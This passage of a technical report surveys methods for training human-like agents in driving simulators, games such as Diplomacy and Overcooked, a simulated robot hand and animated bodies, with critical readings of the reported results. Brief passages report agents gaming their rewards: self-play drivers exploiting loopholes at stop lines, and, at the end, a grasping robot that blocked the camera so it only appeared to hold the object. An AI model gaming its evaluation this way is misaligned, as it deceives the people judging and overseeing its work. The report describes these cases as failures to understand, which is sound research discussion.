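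There may also be little left to gain on this score. Ahmadi and colleagues report that the recorded data itself scores 0.829 and that both RLFTSim and CAT-K stopped improving within one pass through the training data. The same reward raised the score of a weaker starting model, trained for only one pass, from 0.7507 to 0.7642, so the reward helps less when the model already imitates well. They acknowledge that the plateau may reflect flaws in the score. Rahmani and colleagues find that researchers do not yet agree on what realistic simulation means in practice.

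Rewards are more clearly useful when a developer wants something the recordings do not specify. One version of RLFTSim receives a destination for each road user and an extra reward when the road user passes it. The developer chooses the destinations, and the recordings still determine how people drive there. The share of road users that missed their destinations fell from 16.6% to 9.2%, while realism barely changed, from 0.7830 to 0.7819.

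None of these experiments used human comparisons to train a simulator that had already had closed-loop training on recordings. A fair test would start from a CAT-K model, train it on people's choices between its rollouts, and compare the result with the same model trained with a simple collision penalty. Judges who had not seen the training data could then say which traffic looks real, and the rates of yielding, stopping and colliding could be checked against the recordings.

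## Drivers and game partners trained by self-play with some human data

The simulated drivers described so far learned from recordings first, and some of them then trained on a reward. Other researchers train a policy mainly by self-play, in which it acts with or against copies of itself, and use a little human data to keep its behavior close to what people do. Because nearly all the practice happens in simulation, the human data only needs to cover what self-play cannot teach.

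### Why a reward for success leaves conventions open

AlphaZero became strong at chess without learning from human games. Chess has two players, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent does at least as well against any other opponent. This guarantee does not hold when players have to cooperate.

Suppose two cars approach each other on a road without markings. Each can keep to its own right or its own left. If both choose the same side, they pass and each earns +1. If they choose different sides, they crash and each earns −1. If the other car keeps right with probability p, the average rewards are

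keep right: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

keep left: 1 − 2p

In self-play, a copy of the policy drives the other car, so p is also the policy's own probability of keeping right. If p starts slightly above 50%, keeping right earns more and training pushes p toward 100%. If p starts slightly below 50%, training pushes it toward 0%. A policy that settled on the left would crash every time on a road where people keep right, but its training score would not show this, because both outcomes earn a perfect +1 against a copy.

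A little human data can determine which side of the road self-play drivers choose. When p, the probability that a driver keeps right, is 50%, the reward favors neither side, but a weak KL penalty toward a policy cloned from people who keep right raises p. Once p is above 50%, the reward also favors keeping right and raises p further.

A human judge could supply the same fact by comparing a clip of cars keeping left with one of cars keeping right and picking the one that is normal in their country. But the developer first needs clips that differ in that convention, while a driving log shows many conventions together, including ones the developer hadn't thought to ask about.

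Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that a driver rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may not learn the conventions of real driving. It may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

### Overcooked and Diplomacy

Carroll, Shah and colleagues showed the problem with real people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make soup in a cramped kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did well with copies of themselves but much worse with people, who played differently from the copies. The team then trained a policy to imitate recorded human games and used it as the training partner for a new agent, which worked better with people. The human data shaped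 the partner, so the new agent was free to play differently from people as long as it played well with them.

Diplomacy is a harder game in which seven players move simultaneously and compete for territory on a map of Europe. An attack on a defended province usually needs support from another unit, often an ally's. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they signal through moves, for example by supporting a neighbor's unit. A signal's meaning depends on how the other players interpret it. In 2021, *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* presented an agent that had learned the seven-player game without human data, and gave evidence that its strategy was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

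Jacob, Wu and colleagues proposed a remedy called piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). They clone a policy from human games, then search for moves with a high expected result minus a KL penalty for departing from the clone. For a single decision, the solution is the formula from the fork example, with the cloned policy as the reference and the move's expected value as the score. Strengthening the penalty shifts play from strong but unfamiliar moves toward those of the clone.

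In chess and Go, search with this penalty predicted human moves better than the clone alone and played better. In no-press Diplomacy, it predicted human moves about as well as the clone and was much stronger. As with Allie, a search that stays close to the clone probably removes some of the clone's blunders.

Later work kept the penalty during self-play as well as during search, producing an agent called Diplodocus. Two versions of it entered a no-press tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Both had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on an Elo model.

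Cicero, which Meta presented in 2022, also negotiated in English. It combined a language model, trained on human games and their messages, with a planning component that used piKL. In 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

These results measure how well an agent does when it plays with people. An agent cannot win at Diplomacy without allies, so a high score is fairly good evidence that people could work with it. It is weaker evidence that the agent chose each possible move as often as people do, since the agent scored well above them.

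### Spiced self-play

Several teams have applied the idea to driving. *SPACeR* (2025) keeps self-play drivers close to a large SMART model, the imitation model from the traffic sections, trained on Waymo's full set of recordings. Cornelisse and colleagues studied how little human data is enough. They call their two-stage method spiced self-play because a small amount of human data changes the result.

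The first stage clones a policy, called the anchor, from a small sample of Waymo's recordings. It copies only the Waymo car, which an expert was driving by hand, because that car's path is the cleanest in each scene. The main version uses 200 nine-second scenes, or 30 minutes of driving, while the full training set has 500,000 scenes, or 52 days.

In the second stage, they train a new policy from random play. Each scene supplies a road map and a starting point and destination for up to 32 road users, all controlled by copies of the policy. A road user earns +1 for coming within two meters of its destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. Every other step earns nothing. Training runs for 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, about 63 years of driving, and takes 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The algorithm minimizes

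ordinary reinforcement learning loss + 0.075 · KL(anchor, policy)

The KL term is averaged over situations the policy actually gets into, so the anchor influences it in closed loop.

The order inside the KL term matters. The penalty in the fork example averaged over the policy's own behavior. This one averages over the anchor's, so it grows without limit when the policy stops doing something that the anchor does. For a single choice with reward r(a), the best policy becomes

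π(a) = 0.075 · anchor(a) / (m − r(a))

where m is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If both roads at the fork earn the same, the policy keeps the anchor's 70/30 split. If the left road earns 1 more, the policy goes left 98% of the time and still goes right 2% of the time. With the other order and the same strength, right turns would fall below one in a million. Real training involves long sequences of choices and never reaches the exact optimum, but the example shows why this form is less likely to erase uncommon human behavior.

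The anchor drives poorly on its own. When everyone else followed the recordings, the 30-minute version reached its destination without an accident in only 37% of scenes, while the self-play policy trained with the same anchor did so in 97%. The policy therefore got little of its driving skill from the recordings, and the penalty did not stop it from correcting the anchor's mistakes.

### Collisions and realism rank the drivers differently

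Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes. In the collision test, the policy drives the Waymo car and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The policy is counted at fault in a collision if the other vehicle is in front and the policy's car is moving toward it. For the Waymo realism score, the policy controls all road users.

| Training | Recorded driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off the road | Destination reached without either | Realism score |
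|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% | 0.680 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% | 0.725 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% | 0.755 |

Spiced self-play caused the fewest collisions, while imitation produced the most realistic traffic. The two measures reflect different senses of "human-like". The realism score measures how closely a model matches how often people do each thing, which is what imitation trains for. The collision test is closer to measuring how well a model fits in with human partners. A model can closely reproduce the usual range of speeds and gaps and still occasionally merge badly, because a few bad merges hardly change the overall frequencies.

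Adding human data to self-play reduced at-fault collisions and improved the realism score. The at-fault collision rate was 1.4% with ten minutes of recordings and 0.8% with 30 minutes. Increasing the recordings to 30 hours improved neither the collision rate nor the realism score further. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the anchor limits realism.

The clearest change is in speed. Agents trained by pure self-play reached their destination in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for spiced self-play and up to nine for the recorded drivers. Training discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸ = 0.68, while arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53. This encourages agents to drive fast even though the reward has no explicit term for speed. People mostly aim to arrive on time rather than as early as possible.

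Cars trained by pure self-play were an average of 13.3 meters from the recorded position along the direction of travel and 2.4 meters to the side, so they mostly took the human route at the wrong pace. Spiced self-play reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 meters. When the team watched the rollouts, they also saw it keep longer gaps and yield more at junctions. Its at-fault collisions were less severe too. In 2% of them, the car's speed changed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with about 23% for pure self-play.

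Some of the comparisons overstate the new method's advantage. The share of scenes that ended well was almost the same with human data (96.8%) as without it (96.7%), because human data made collisions rarer but leaving the road more common. SMART's 65.4% is hard to interpret, because SMART usually continues a scene without being given a destination, while the self-play policies are given theirs. Besides the 30 minutes, the policy's human training data included the starting points and destinations of road users in 50,000 recorded scenes, which come from about 125 hours of driving. With ten scenes instead of 50,000, the at-fault rate of spiced self-play was 14%.

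### What replayed traffic can test

Because replayed cars do not react, a policy cannot avoid every collision in this test. Counting only at-fault collisions makes the test somewhat fairer, but it may favor a cautious driver. Based on the table, collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from about 0.6% with pure self-play to 1.3% with spiced self-play, possibly because the spiced policy yields more often and a replayed car behind it cannot brake.

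A policy can also specialize in replayed traffic, which never responds to it. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies only among replayed cars, with no copies, the policies had at-fault collision rates of 0.2% to 0.3% in the replay test, lower than any spiced policy. But they collided more often than spiced policies when every car on the road was a copy (0.8% to 1.2%).

The team ran a harder test on the 200 scenes in which the Waymo car's path crossed the most other paths. They also replaced the replayed traffic with vehicles that follow a lane and use a simple rule to keep their distance from the car ahead.

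| Training | At-fault collisions with replayed traffic | At-fault collisions with rule-based traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Spiced, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Spiced, 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Spiced, 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 2.7% | not tested |

In these scenes the 30-minute policy does as well as imitation, although the paper's text describes the earlier margins as unchanged. Human data still seems to help when traffic reacts, but less consistently. The three-hour policy did hardly better than pure self-play, and the standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5 points. Researchers tested the Overcooked and Diplomacy agents with people, but the driving study used stand-ins, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far its results apply to real roads.

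### GIGAFLOW and conventions written as rules

The strongest evidence that human recordings may be unnecessary comes from Apple's *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025). The team trained a driving policy without any human driving data, for 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in the GIGAFLOW simulator. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

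GIGAFLOW puts up to 150 road users on one of eight synthetic maps, and one network with six million parameters controls all of them. Each road user gets a reward for reaching its goals, avoiding collisions and staying centered in and aligned with its lane, and a penalty for running red lights and stop signs and for harsh acceleration or jerk. The simulator draws random weights on these terms for each road user, and the network receives only the weights of the road user it is controlling. Some drivers therefore learn to be cautious, others often run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic.

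The randomness is another way to deal with conventions. When its partners vary this much, a policy cannot rely on their habits and has to respond to what each one does. In one test, a GIGAFLOW car turned left when an oncoming car yielded and waited when it did not. This kind of training aims to produce a driver that can handle many conventions, including human ones, without knowing in advance which it will meet.

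The same policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. In 44,097 scenes from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions. The team reviewed them all and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. It also scored 0.62 on the Waymo realism score, ahead of several imitation models. The spiced self-play study reports 0.680 to 0.755, but it may use a different version of the score, so the results may not be comparable.

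In the paper's tests on recorded scenes, the vehicles around the policy followed a simple distance-keeping rule, along recorded human paths in the Waymo scenes and along lane centers in another benchmark, so the paper's phrase "amidst human drivers" overstates how human the traffic was. The often-repeated figure of 17.5 years of driving between incidents comes from traffic made up entirely of copies of the policy, with their weights set to put safety first, so it is weak evidence of how the policy would do among people.

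Researchers disagree about how much human knowledge GIGAFLOW contains. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call the reward minimalistic and say they avoided delicate reward terms. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms and call this approach labor-intensive and brittle. Eugene Vinitsky is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is partly a result of one researcher asking a different question.

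The reward does include several human conventions. The policy receives the direction of every lane, and the lane-alignment term rewards it for driving in that direction. Other terms and inputs cover speed limits, traffic lights, stop signs and the acceleration that passengers will tolerate. Someone had to know these rules and write them down. That is easy for which side of the road to drive on, because traffic law specifies it, but much harder for how long a driver should wait before taking a gap.

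*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a later attempt, which trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, without human driving data. The policies almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed junctions without colliding, but they had trouble with conventions that depend on other people. They found loopholes in the reward at traffic-light stop lines, ignored stop signs and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. They also fell short of GIGAFLOW on two of its benchmarks. The team trained at a smaller scale, so more training might fix some of these faults. Self-play teaches policies to rely on cooperation when every other driver is a copy, which would be dangerous among people who do not give way.

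### Moving to a new city

Driving conventions differ between cities, so a policy cloned from recordings in one may drive badly in another. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) test whether self-play can replace recordings from the new city. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy cloned from 3,200 nine-second scenes in one city, then trains it by self-play on a map of the new city, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the original policy. The reward is almost the same as in spiced self-play, with +1 for reaching the destination and −0.75 for colliding or leaving the road.

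The main experiment moves a policy from Boston, where people drive on the right, to Singapore, where they drive on the left. Copies of the policy control everyone on the road.

| Policy | Destination reached | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned in Boston | 42% | 0.680 |
| Cloned in Singapore | 55% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, Boston to Singapore | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded Singapore drivers, replayed in the simulator | 88% | 0.806 |

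The ranges for NOMAD come from different points in its training, and the versions that reached the destination most often were slightly less realistic. Self-play on the Singapore map without the Boston policy reached nearly every destination, but its realism stopped improving well below NOMAD's, mainly because its speeds and accelerations were less human-like. Self-play in Boston with the Boston policy transferred poorly to Singapore. Adding the 3,200 Singapore recordings to training improved results only modestly.

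Much of the gain came from staying on the road and avoiding collisions, not from learning conventions. Before self-play, the Boston policy left the road in 36% of Singapore scenes and collided in about 4%, and afterward both figures were below 1%. Flipping the Singapore map so that traffic kept to the right raised the Boston policy's success rate only from 42.3% to 44.0%. The shape of the roads seems to matter more than the side people drive on, at least for a cloned policy trained on only eight hours of scenes.

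In one Boston scene, a policy cloned from Singapore driving kept to the left and collided head-on with another car after 3.6 seconds, while the NOMAD version kept to the right. The NOMAD version did not learn this directly from the reward or from Boston drivers. It probably learned it from the training scenes, which place each car in a lane that runs in the correct direction and put its destination further along the same route. The map would then have supplied the convention, much as the lane directions did in GIGAFLOW.

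Wang and colleagues also checked for private conventions by training NOMAD five separate times and having the resulting policies drive among one another. The policies reached their destinations as often with each other as with their own copies, about 94% of the time in both cases for the most successful version. This is probably because all five started from the same cloned policy and stayed near it. NOMAD reached fewer destinations in replayed traffic, which the team attributes to merges that work only if the other driver gives way.

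The human knowledge in these systems took different forms:

| System | Taken from recordings | Written down by people |
|---|---|---|
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes of driving, plus starting points and destinations from 50,000 scenes | Reward for the destination, penalties for collisions and leaving the road |
| GIGAFLOW | Nothing | Nine reward terms, lane directions, speed limits, traffic signals |
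| NOMAD | 3,200 scenes from the first city, plus typical speeds and traffic density in the new one | Lane map of the new city, and the same simple kind of reward |

In the experiment, NOMAD's typical speeds and traffic density came from Singapore recordings, though road sensors and posted limits could supply them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map does not capture local driving culture, such as how small a gap drivers accept or when they let someone in. A short recording from the new city could show these habits, and the spiced self-play results suggest that 30 minutes might be enough to make a difference. The two methods have not yet been combined. The Singapore recordings helped only modestly in NOMAD's own comparison, which is a reason not to expect too much from the combination, unless the realism score overlooks these habits.

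## Game characters rated by human judges

The driving studies measured human-likeness against recordings. Researchers who build game characters more often define it by judges' ratings.

### The BotPrize and scores above real people

In the BotPrize, an Unreal Tournament contest, judges tried to tell bots (computer-controlled players) from people. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* describes how Karpov, Schrum and Miikkulainen later checked bots for this contest with written rules that caught mistakes such as running in circles, bumping into things, standing still or falling off the map. According to the title of their 2013 chapter, the bot's believable movement came from playing back recordings of human players.

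In 2012 the judges reportedly mistook the winning bots for people more often than they correctly identified the human players. If so, the result is mostly evidence about the judges rather than the bots.

Suppose that a contest has equal numbers of human and bot clips, and that human(x) and bot(x) are the shares of each that show behavior x. A judge who knew both shares would say "human" with probability human(x)/(human(x) + bot(x)), like the best possible discriminator. On average, this judge would say "human" more often for people than for bots, by a margin of

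½ · Σ (human(x) − bot(x))² / (human(x) + bot(x))

The margin is never negative, and it is zero only when bots do each thing exactly as often as people do. So if bots reliably outscore people, the judges must be wrong about how people play.

Suppose players run straight to a target 60% of the time, hesitate 30% of the time and bump into a wall 10% of the time. Judges say "human" for 60% of the straight runs, 40% of the hesitations and 20% of the bumps. The real players score 0.36 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 50%. A bot that always runs straight scores 60%, although it never hesitates or bumps into a wall, which players do 40% of the time. A policy trained on these judges' votes would learn to stop hesitating.

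A small contest could also produce such a result by chance, or because people play oddly when they know they are in a test. The bots' reported lead is therefore weak evidence on its own. However, the votes published in a later study of a simulated hand, described below, show the same pattern.

### Telling players from navigation agents

In the *Navigation Turing Test* study, characters ran across the map of a commercial 3D game to one of 16 goals. The team trained two agents by reinforcement learning, without human data. Both gained reward for getting closer to the goal and 1 point for reaching it, and lost 1 point for dying and 0.01 at every step. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, such as the angle and distance to the goal. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse depth image, so its information was closer to a player's.

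The judges were 60 employees of the team's institution, in two groups of 30. Each judge watched ten pairs of videos and chose the one in each pair that they thought was more likely to show a human player. Six pairs compared a real player with an agent, and four compared the agents with each other.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shown against real players | Hybrid | Symbolic |
| Judges correctly picked the player | 84% | 77% |
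| Judges picked the hybrid agent over the symbolic one | 78% | 62% |

Judges recognized real players well above chance. They thought the hybrid agent was more human-like when they saw both agents side by side, yet found it slightly easier to tell from a person. A reward model cannot reproduce this pattern because it gives each behavior one fixed score, so if the hybrid agent scores higher than the symbolic agent, it must also come closer to beating the human. The difference between 84% and 77% is barely statistically significant, and the two groups saw different videos, so it may not be real. The gap between 78% and 62% is clearer. The team matched the videos' characteristics across the groups and suspects that the other clips a judge sees, such as those of real players, influence their judgment.

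The team also trained six classifiers to replace the judges, using videos and movement data to recognize whether a person or an agent had produced a run. It labeled each run by its actual source because it assumed that human judgments would be too costly to collect for training. The training data included 100 recordings from four players, and the test used recordings from three others.

The classifiers' accuracy on the test ranged from 58% to 85%. The two best received only the character's position over time, while those given video, which the judges also watched, probably overfitted. The majority of judges had picked the real player in every pair that included one, so agreeing with the judges on these pairs meant identifying the player. When both characters were agents, and so neither answer was correct by definition, all six classifiers predicted the judges' choices poorly, and some ranked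 clips in roughly the opposite order to the judges.

The classifiers could detect an agent but could not tell which of two agents was more human-like, which developers need to know to improve their agents. The paper recommends against using the classifiers as a reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier.

### An agent that judges could not tell from people

Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, set out to build an agent that would pass the same test. They watched videos of the two earlier agents and identified three faults. The agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved too slowly. The team then made two changes to the hybrid agent:

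- It added penalties to the reward for sharp camera changes, for hitting a wall (0.05 each time) and for covering too little ground in a step (0.01).
- It gave the agent six turning angles to each side instead of three, so that it could turn more smoothly.

The method as described uses no demonstrations. The human knowledge came from people who watched the agents fail, decided what looked wrong and wrote it down as rules.

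The team recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Fifty judges compared real players with the hybrid agent, 50 with the symbolic agent and 92 with the new agent. Each judged six pairs. The median judge was right in five of the six pairs (83%) for each of the older agents and in three (50%) for the new one. Judges who knew the game, or action games in general, did no better than the others.

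An agent passed if the 95% confidence interval for the median judge's accuracy included 50%. This rule is lenient because, with six pairs per judge, the median can hardly take any value between 50% and 67%. If every judge had a 55% chance of being right on each pair, the median judge would still most likely get three out of six. The result shows that the agent had become much harder to detect, but a small difference may remain. All 92 judges saw the same six pairs, so the result covers only a few of the agent's runs.

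The team classified 395 of the judges' explanations for their choices. The judges mentioned smoothness of movement most often, along with whether the character seemed to have a goal and whether it responded to its surroundings, for example by collecting power-ups. Most judges associated smooth, purposeful movement with humans.

Judges with lower accuracy more often gave smoothness as a reason to think a character was *not* human, apparently because they expected an AI to move more perfectly than a person. One judge took a brief bump into a wall as a sign of a distracted human, although the team had just trained its agent to avoid walls. These cues depend on what judges believe about AI, so they could change as people see more of it.

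The question was also ambiguous. It asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world", to capture whether a character was convincing. In a sample of 53 explanations, 11 judges clearly answered based on how a person would control a game character, and only two clearly answered the question as written. The rest were unclear. The two readings can conflict, since sidestepping to dodge attacks is normal for a player but strange for a pedestrian. Game recordings are evidence only of how people control game characters, so a developer who wants realistic pedestrians would need other recordings or judges.

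Milani and colleagues chose videos over a live test partly because judging while playing can distract people. In earlier work, some players had focused on judging and neglected playing, or the reverse. But a judge watching a video cannot block the character's path to see how it reacts.

### Choosing among short human movements

Another approach takes movements from people and uses reinforcement learning to choose between them. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on a simulated robot hand rather than a game character in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*. The hand had to open a door, hammer a nail, turn a pen to a given angle, or pick up a ball and move it. For each task, they had 25 recordings of a person controlling the hand and used 22 for training.

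Their method, called macro action quantization (MAQ), uses macro actions, which are short sequences of actions that the agent carries out as a single choice:

1. A program cuts the recordings into overlapping pieces, typically nine actions long.
2. A network compresses each piece, together with the situation in which it began, into a list of numbers. It then replaces that list with the nearest of typically 16 entries in a "codebook".
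3. A second network learns to rebuild the original nine actions from the codebook entry and the situation.
4. A policy learns by reinforcement learning to choose one of the 16 entries. The second network turns the choice into nine actions, the hand performs them, and the policy chooses again.

The policy's reward comes from the task, and the codebook limits the policy to movements that resemble the recorded ones. No one compares clips during training, and the judges only evaluated the final result.

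Guo and colleagues combined the method with three existing reinforcement learning algorithms. SAC learns only from its own practice, while IQL and RLPD also learn from the recordings. Nineteen judges took two tests. In the first, they saw a recording of a person next to a clip of an agent and picked the one they thought was human. In the second, they saw two clips, often from two agents, and picked the one that seemed more human-like.

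| | Chosen over the human clip | Pairings won in the ranking test | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | | 74% | 100% |
| Macro actions with RLPD | 39% | 71% | 52% |
| Macro actions with SAC | 34% | 61% | 28% |
| Macro actions with IQL | 32% | 61% | 39% |
| Behavior cloning | 24% | 43% | 11% |
| RLPD alone | 24% | 38% | 68% |
| IQL alone | 13% | 38% | 14% |
| SAC alone | 19% | 14% | 19% |

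Macro actions made all three algorithms look more human. The 14% figure applies only to SAC, the one algorithm that used no human recordings, though people sometimes cite it for plain reinforcement learning in general. On average, SAC's movements were further from the human recordings than random actions were.

Some agents that succeeded less often seemed more human to the judges. RLPD alone succeeded most often but won only 38% of its pairings. It opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of the hand, and it drove the nail in with one violent blow, while the macro-action version struck several times. The simulator stopped every attempt after 200 steps, but people needed 451 on average to hammer in the nail. When Guo and colleagues allowed 450 steps, the success rate of macro actions with RLPD rose from 56% to 72%. With IQL, macro actions never completed the hammer task within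 the limit, yet four judges ranked that agent the most human-like of all.

Behavior cloning's 43% is a poor measure of how useful demonstrations can be. With 22 recordings per task, the cloned policy succeeded in 2% of door attempts, 1% of ball attempts and no hammer attempts, probably because of compounding error. Judges who saw it fail had an easy reason to call it non-human. The macro-action agents used the same recordings, so their advantage comes from using demonstrations better and from closed-loop practice.

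### Opponents and clip selection

Judges chose the best kind of agent only 39% of the time when they compared it directly with a human clip, even though the best agent's 71% was close to the 74% for people. With about 76 judgments per agent, the standard error is just under 6 percentage points, so 39% is probably below the 50% expected if judges could not tell the two apart.

The share of pairings a competitor wins depends on its opponents. People and the best agent both won most of their pairings with weak agents, which brought their averages closer together. If the reward model's formula held, an agent that beats people 39% of the time would win roughly 63% of its pairings against the opponents in the first test. The reported 71% is higher, perhaps by chance or because the schedule showed some pairs more often than others. The test had at most 17 pairings for eight competitors, and covering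 every pair once takes 28.

*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) repeated both 2025 tests with 22 judges but left behavior cloning and the three plain algorithms out of the ranking. Macro actions with RLPD scored 37% against human clips, close to the earlier 39%. In the ranking, the same method fell from 71% to 48%, while people scored 71%. Most of the apparent tie between people and agents in 2025 therefore came from the weak competitors.

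The newer study adds a second codebook. The policy chooses among up to 64 fine-grained entries. Each maps to the nearest of 16 coarser entries, and only the coarser entry determines the movement. The policy still has at most 16 possible movements in any situation, but these cover the recordings more closely. The second codebook, combined with RLPD, raised average task success from 52% to 61%. The new agent beat the human clip in 43% of trials and won 54% of its ranking pairings, the highest of any agent in both tests. Each agent had only about 53 trials against human clips, so the standard error is about 7 points and 43% is not reliably different from 37%. Luqman and colleagues acknowledge that the study needs more judges and formal significance tests.

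The choice of clips also affects these numbers. Guo and colleagues do not explain how they chose theirs. Luqman and colleagues, who say they closely follow the 2025 procedure, recorded 25 runs for each agent and task, ranked them by a combination of task success and human-likeness, and showed judges clips from the top five. If the 2025 study did the same, its ranking compares the best fifth of each agent's runs.

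Selecting each agent's best runs favors agents that are sometimes good, even when the same rule applies to every agent. In the 2025 tests, macro actions with RLPD moved the ball successfully in 17% of attempts, or about four runs in 25. A top five would contain all four successes and leave out nearly all of the failures. An agent that never succeeds has no good runs to select, and one that behaves the same way every time gains nothing from selection. The selected runs can show that an agent is able to look human, but a developer who needs simulated people has to know how it behaves in ordinary runs.

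### When judges rank real people lower

The pen task shows the same pattern reported from the BotPrize, and its votes are published. In 2025, six of the 19 judges ranked macro actions with IQL as the most human-like, five chose RLPD alone, and only two chose the human recording. Random picks among the eight competitors would give each about 2.4 votes, so the recording did no better than chance. These are too few votes to show that people rank below the agents, but they show that judges could not recognize the person.

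One reason is that the recordings show people operating a simulated hand remotely, which makes their movements jerkier than normal. Luqman and colleagues report that a judge called a recording of a person non-human because the hand overshot its target twice and corrected itself. The judge may still have been right that people don't usually move a ball that way.

The recordings show people operating a hand by remote control, so a policy that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce the effects of remote control. Judges can notice these effects because they know how hands normally move, which is a good reason to use human judgments. Recordings of people using their own hands would supply the same information directly, if someone could transfer them to the simulated hand.

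### Comparisons that choose one human behavior

The studies described so far used judges only to evaluate agents or to inspire rules. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained a game character on comparisons, though these were made by a program rather than by human judges. The character plays Bleeding Edge, an online combat game for two teams of four. Players start on a small island and run to one of three jump pads, which launch them to different parts of the main map. Human players use all three, but the researchers wanted a character that always uses the same one.

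They followed the recipe for language models described at the start of the report:

1. **Cloning.** A network with 103 million parameters learned to predict players' controller inputs from the screen image, using 9,875 hours of recorded play. In 1,000 test runs it reached a jump pad 56% of the time and favored the middle one, as people do.
2. **Cloning on selected recordings.** The team trained it further on 300 successful recordings, 100 for each pad. It now reached a pad in 89% of runs and used the three about equally.
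3. **Comparisons.** The team recorded 2,400 runs of this agent and set 1,000 aside for training a reward model. A program ranked a run to the preferred pad above a run to another pad, and that above a run that reached none. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The agent played 9,600 more runs, about a day of game time, and learned from the reward model's score for each complete run.

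Jelley and colleagues report that the resulting agent consistently reached the chosen pad. When the reward model reused the cloned network's internal representation of the game, about 100 comparisons were enough for it to agree with the program's rankings more than 90% of the time on new runs. They estimate that a person could make 100 comparisons in less than an hour. A reward model that received a random summary of the screen did worse with any number of comparisons, so what the network had learned by imitating players also helped the reward model rank runs.

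The comparisons trained the agent toward the human behavior the designer wanted, which could not be learned from the recordings alone. They did not make the character more human-like, because players already run to all three pads. A designer might also want a cautious ally, or an opponent who never behaves like a malicious player, and may find it easier to choose between clips than to write a reward.

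The trained agent lost the variety that the cloned agent had learned, as at the fork with two roads. Suppose that the reward model gives 1 to the preferred pad, 0.5 to the others and 0 to a failure. Suppose also that training starts from the cloned agent, which reached each pad about 30% of the time, and uses a KL penalty with strength b = 0.1. The best policy would then go to the preferred pad in about 99% of runs.

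Here the training was meant to stop the agent from going to the other two pads. The preference for shorter runs is less clearly harmless. It was meant only to rank runs within each group, but it also rewards the agent for taking the fastest route to the chosen pad. People wander, look around and take different paths, and a policy that follows this score closely would do so less and less. To keep the full range of human routes to a single destination, a designer would have to leave speed out of the comparisons or choose clips that differ only in their destination.

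The cloned agent's preference for the middle pad largely disappeared after step 2, because the team had chosen 100 recordings of each pad. Training on 100 recordings of a single pad might have achieved much of the final goal without any comparisons, although Jelley and colleagues expect that designers will often lack enough clean recordings of the behavior they want. An agent trained only on the 300 selected recordings failed to reach a pad in about 20% of runs, compared with about 10% for the agent that had first learned from everyone's general play. The agent with this earlier training was often better at finding its way back when it drifted from the recorded routes.

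## Animated bodies that move like people

In character animation, the main goal is for a body in a physics simulation to walk, turn and fall as a person would. Peng and colleagues (2018) note in *DeepMimic* that characters rewarded only for getting somewhere tend to move their limbs needlessly and walk asymmetrically, and that penalties for effort or impact often bring only modest improvements. Researchers have therefore turned to human data, some using people's comparisons of movements and others using recordings of people moving.

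### A backflip from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a one-legged robot with three motorized joints, to flip backward, land upright and repeat. They made the 900 comparisons themselves instead of leaving them to contractors, while the robot practiced for about 70 hours of simulated time.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the result with a Hopper trained on a reward that the researchers spent two hours writing:

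backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × motor work + 0.05 × backward speed)

This version also learned to flip, but its developers at OpenAI found it "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on comparisons. No outside judges checked that impression, and elegance is different from human-likeness. No person has Hopper's body, so there was no human recording for it to match, but comparisons could still specify the flip.

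The method depends on what the judge can see. In another task, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

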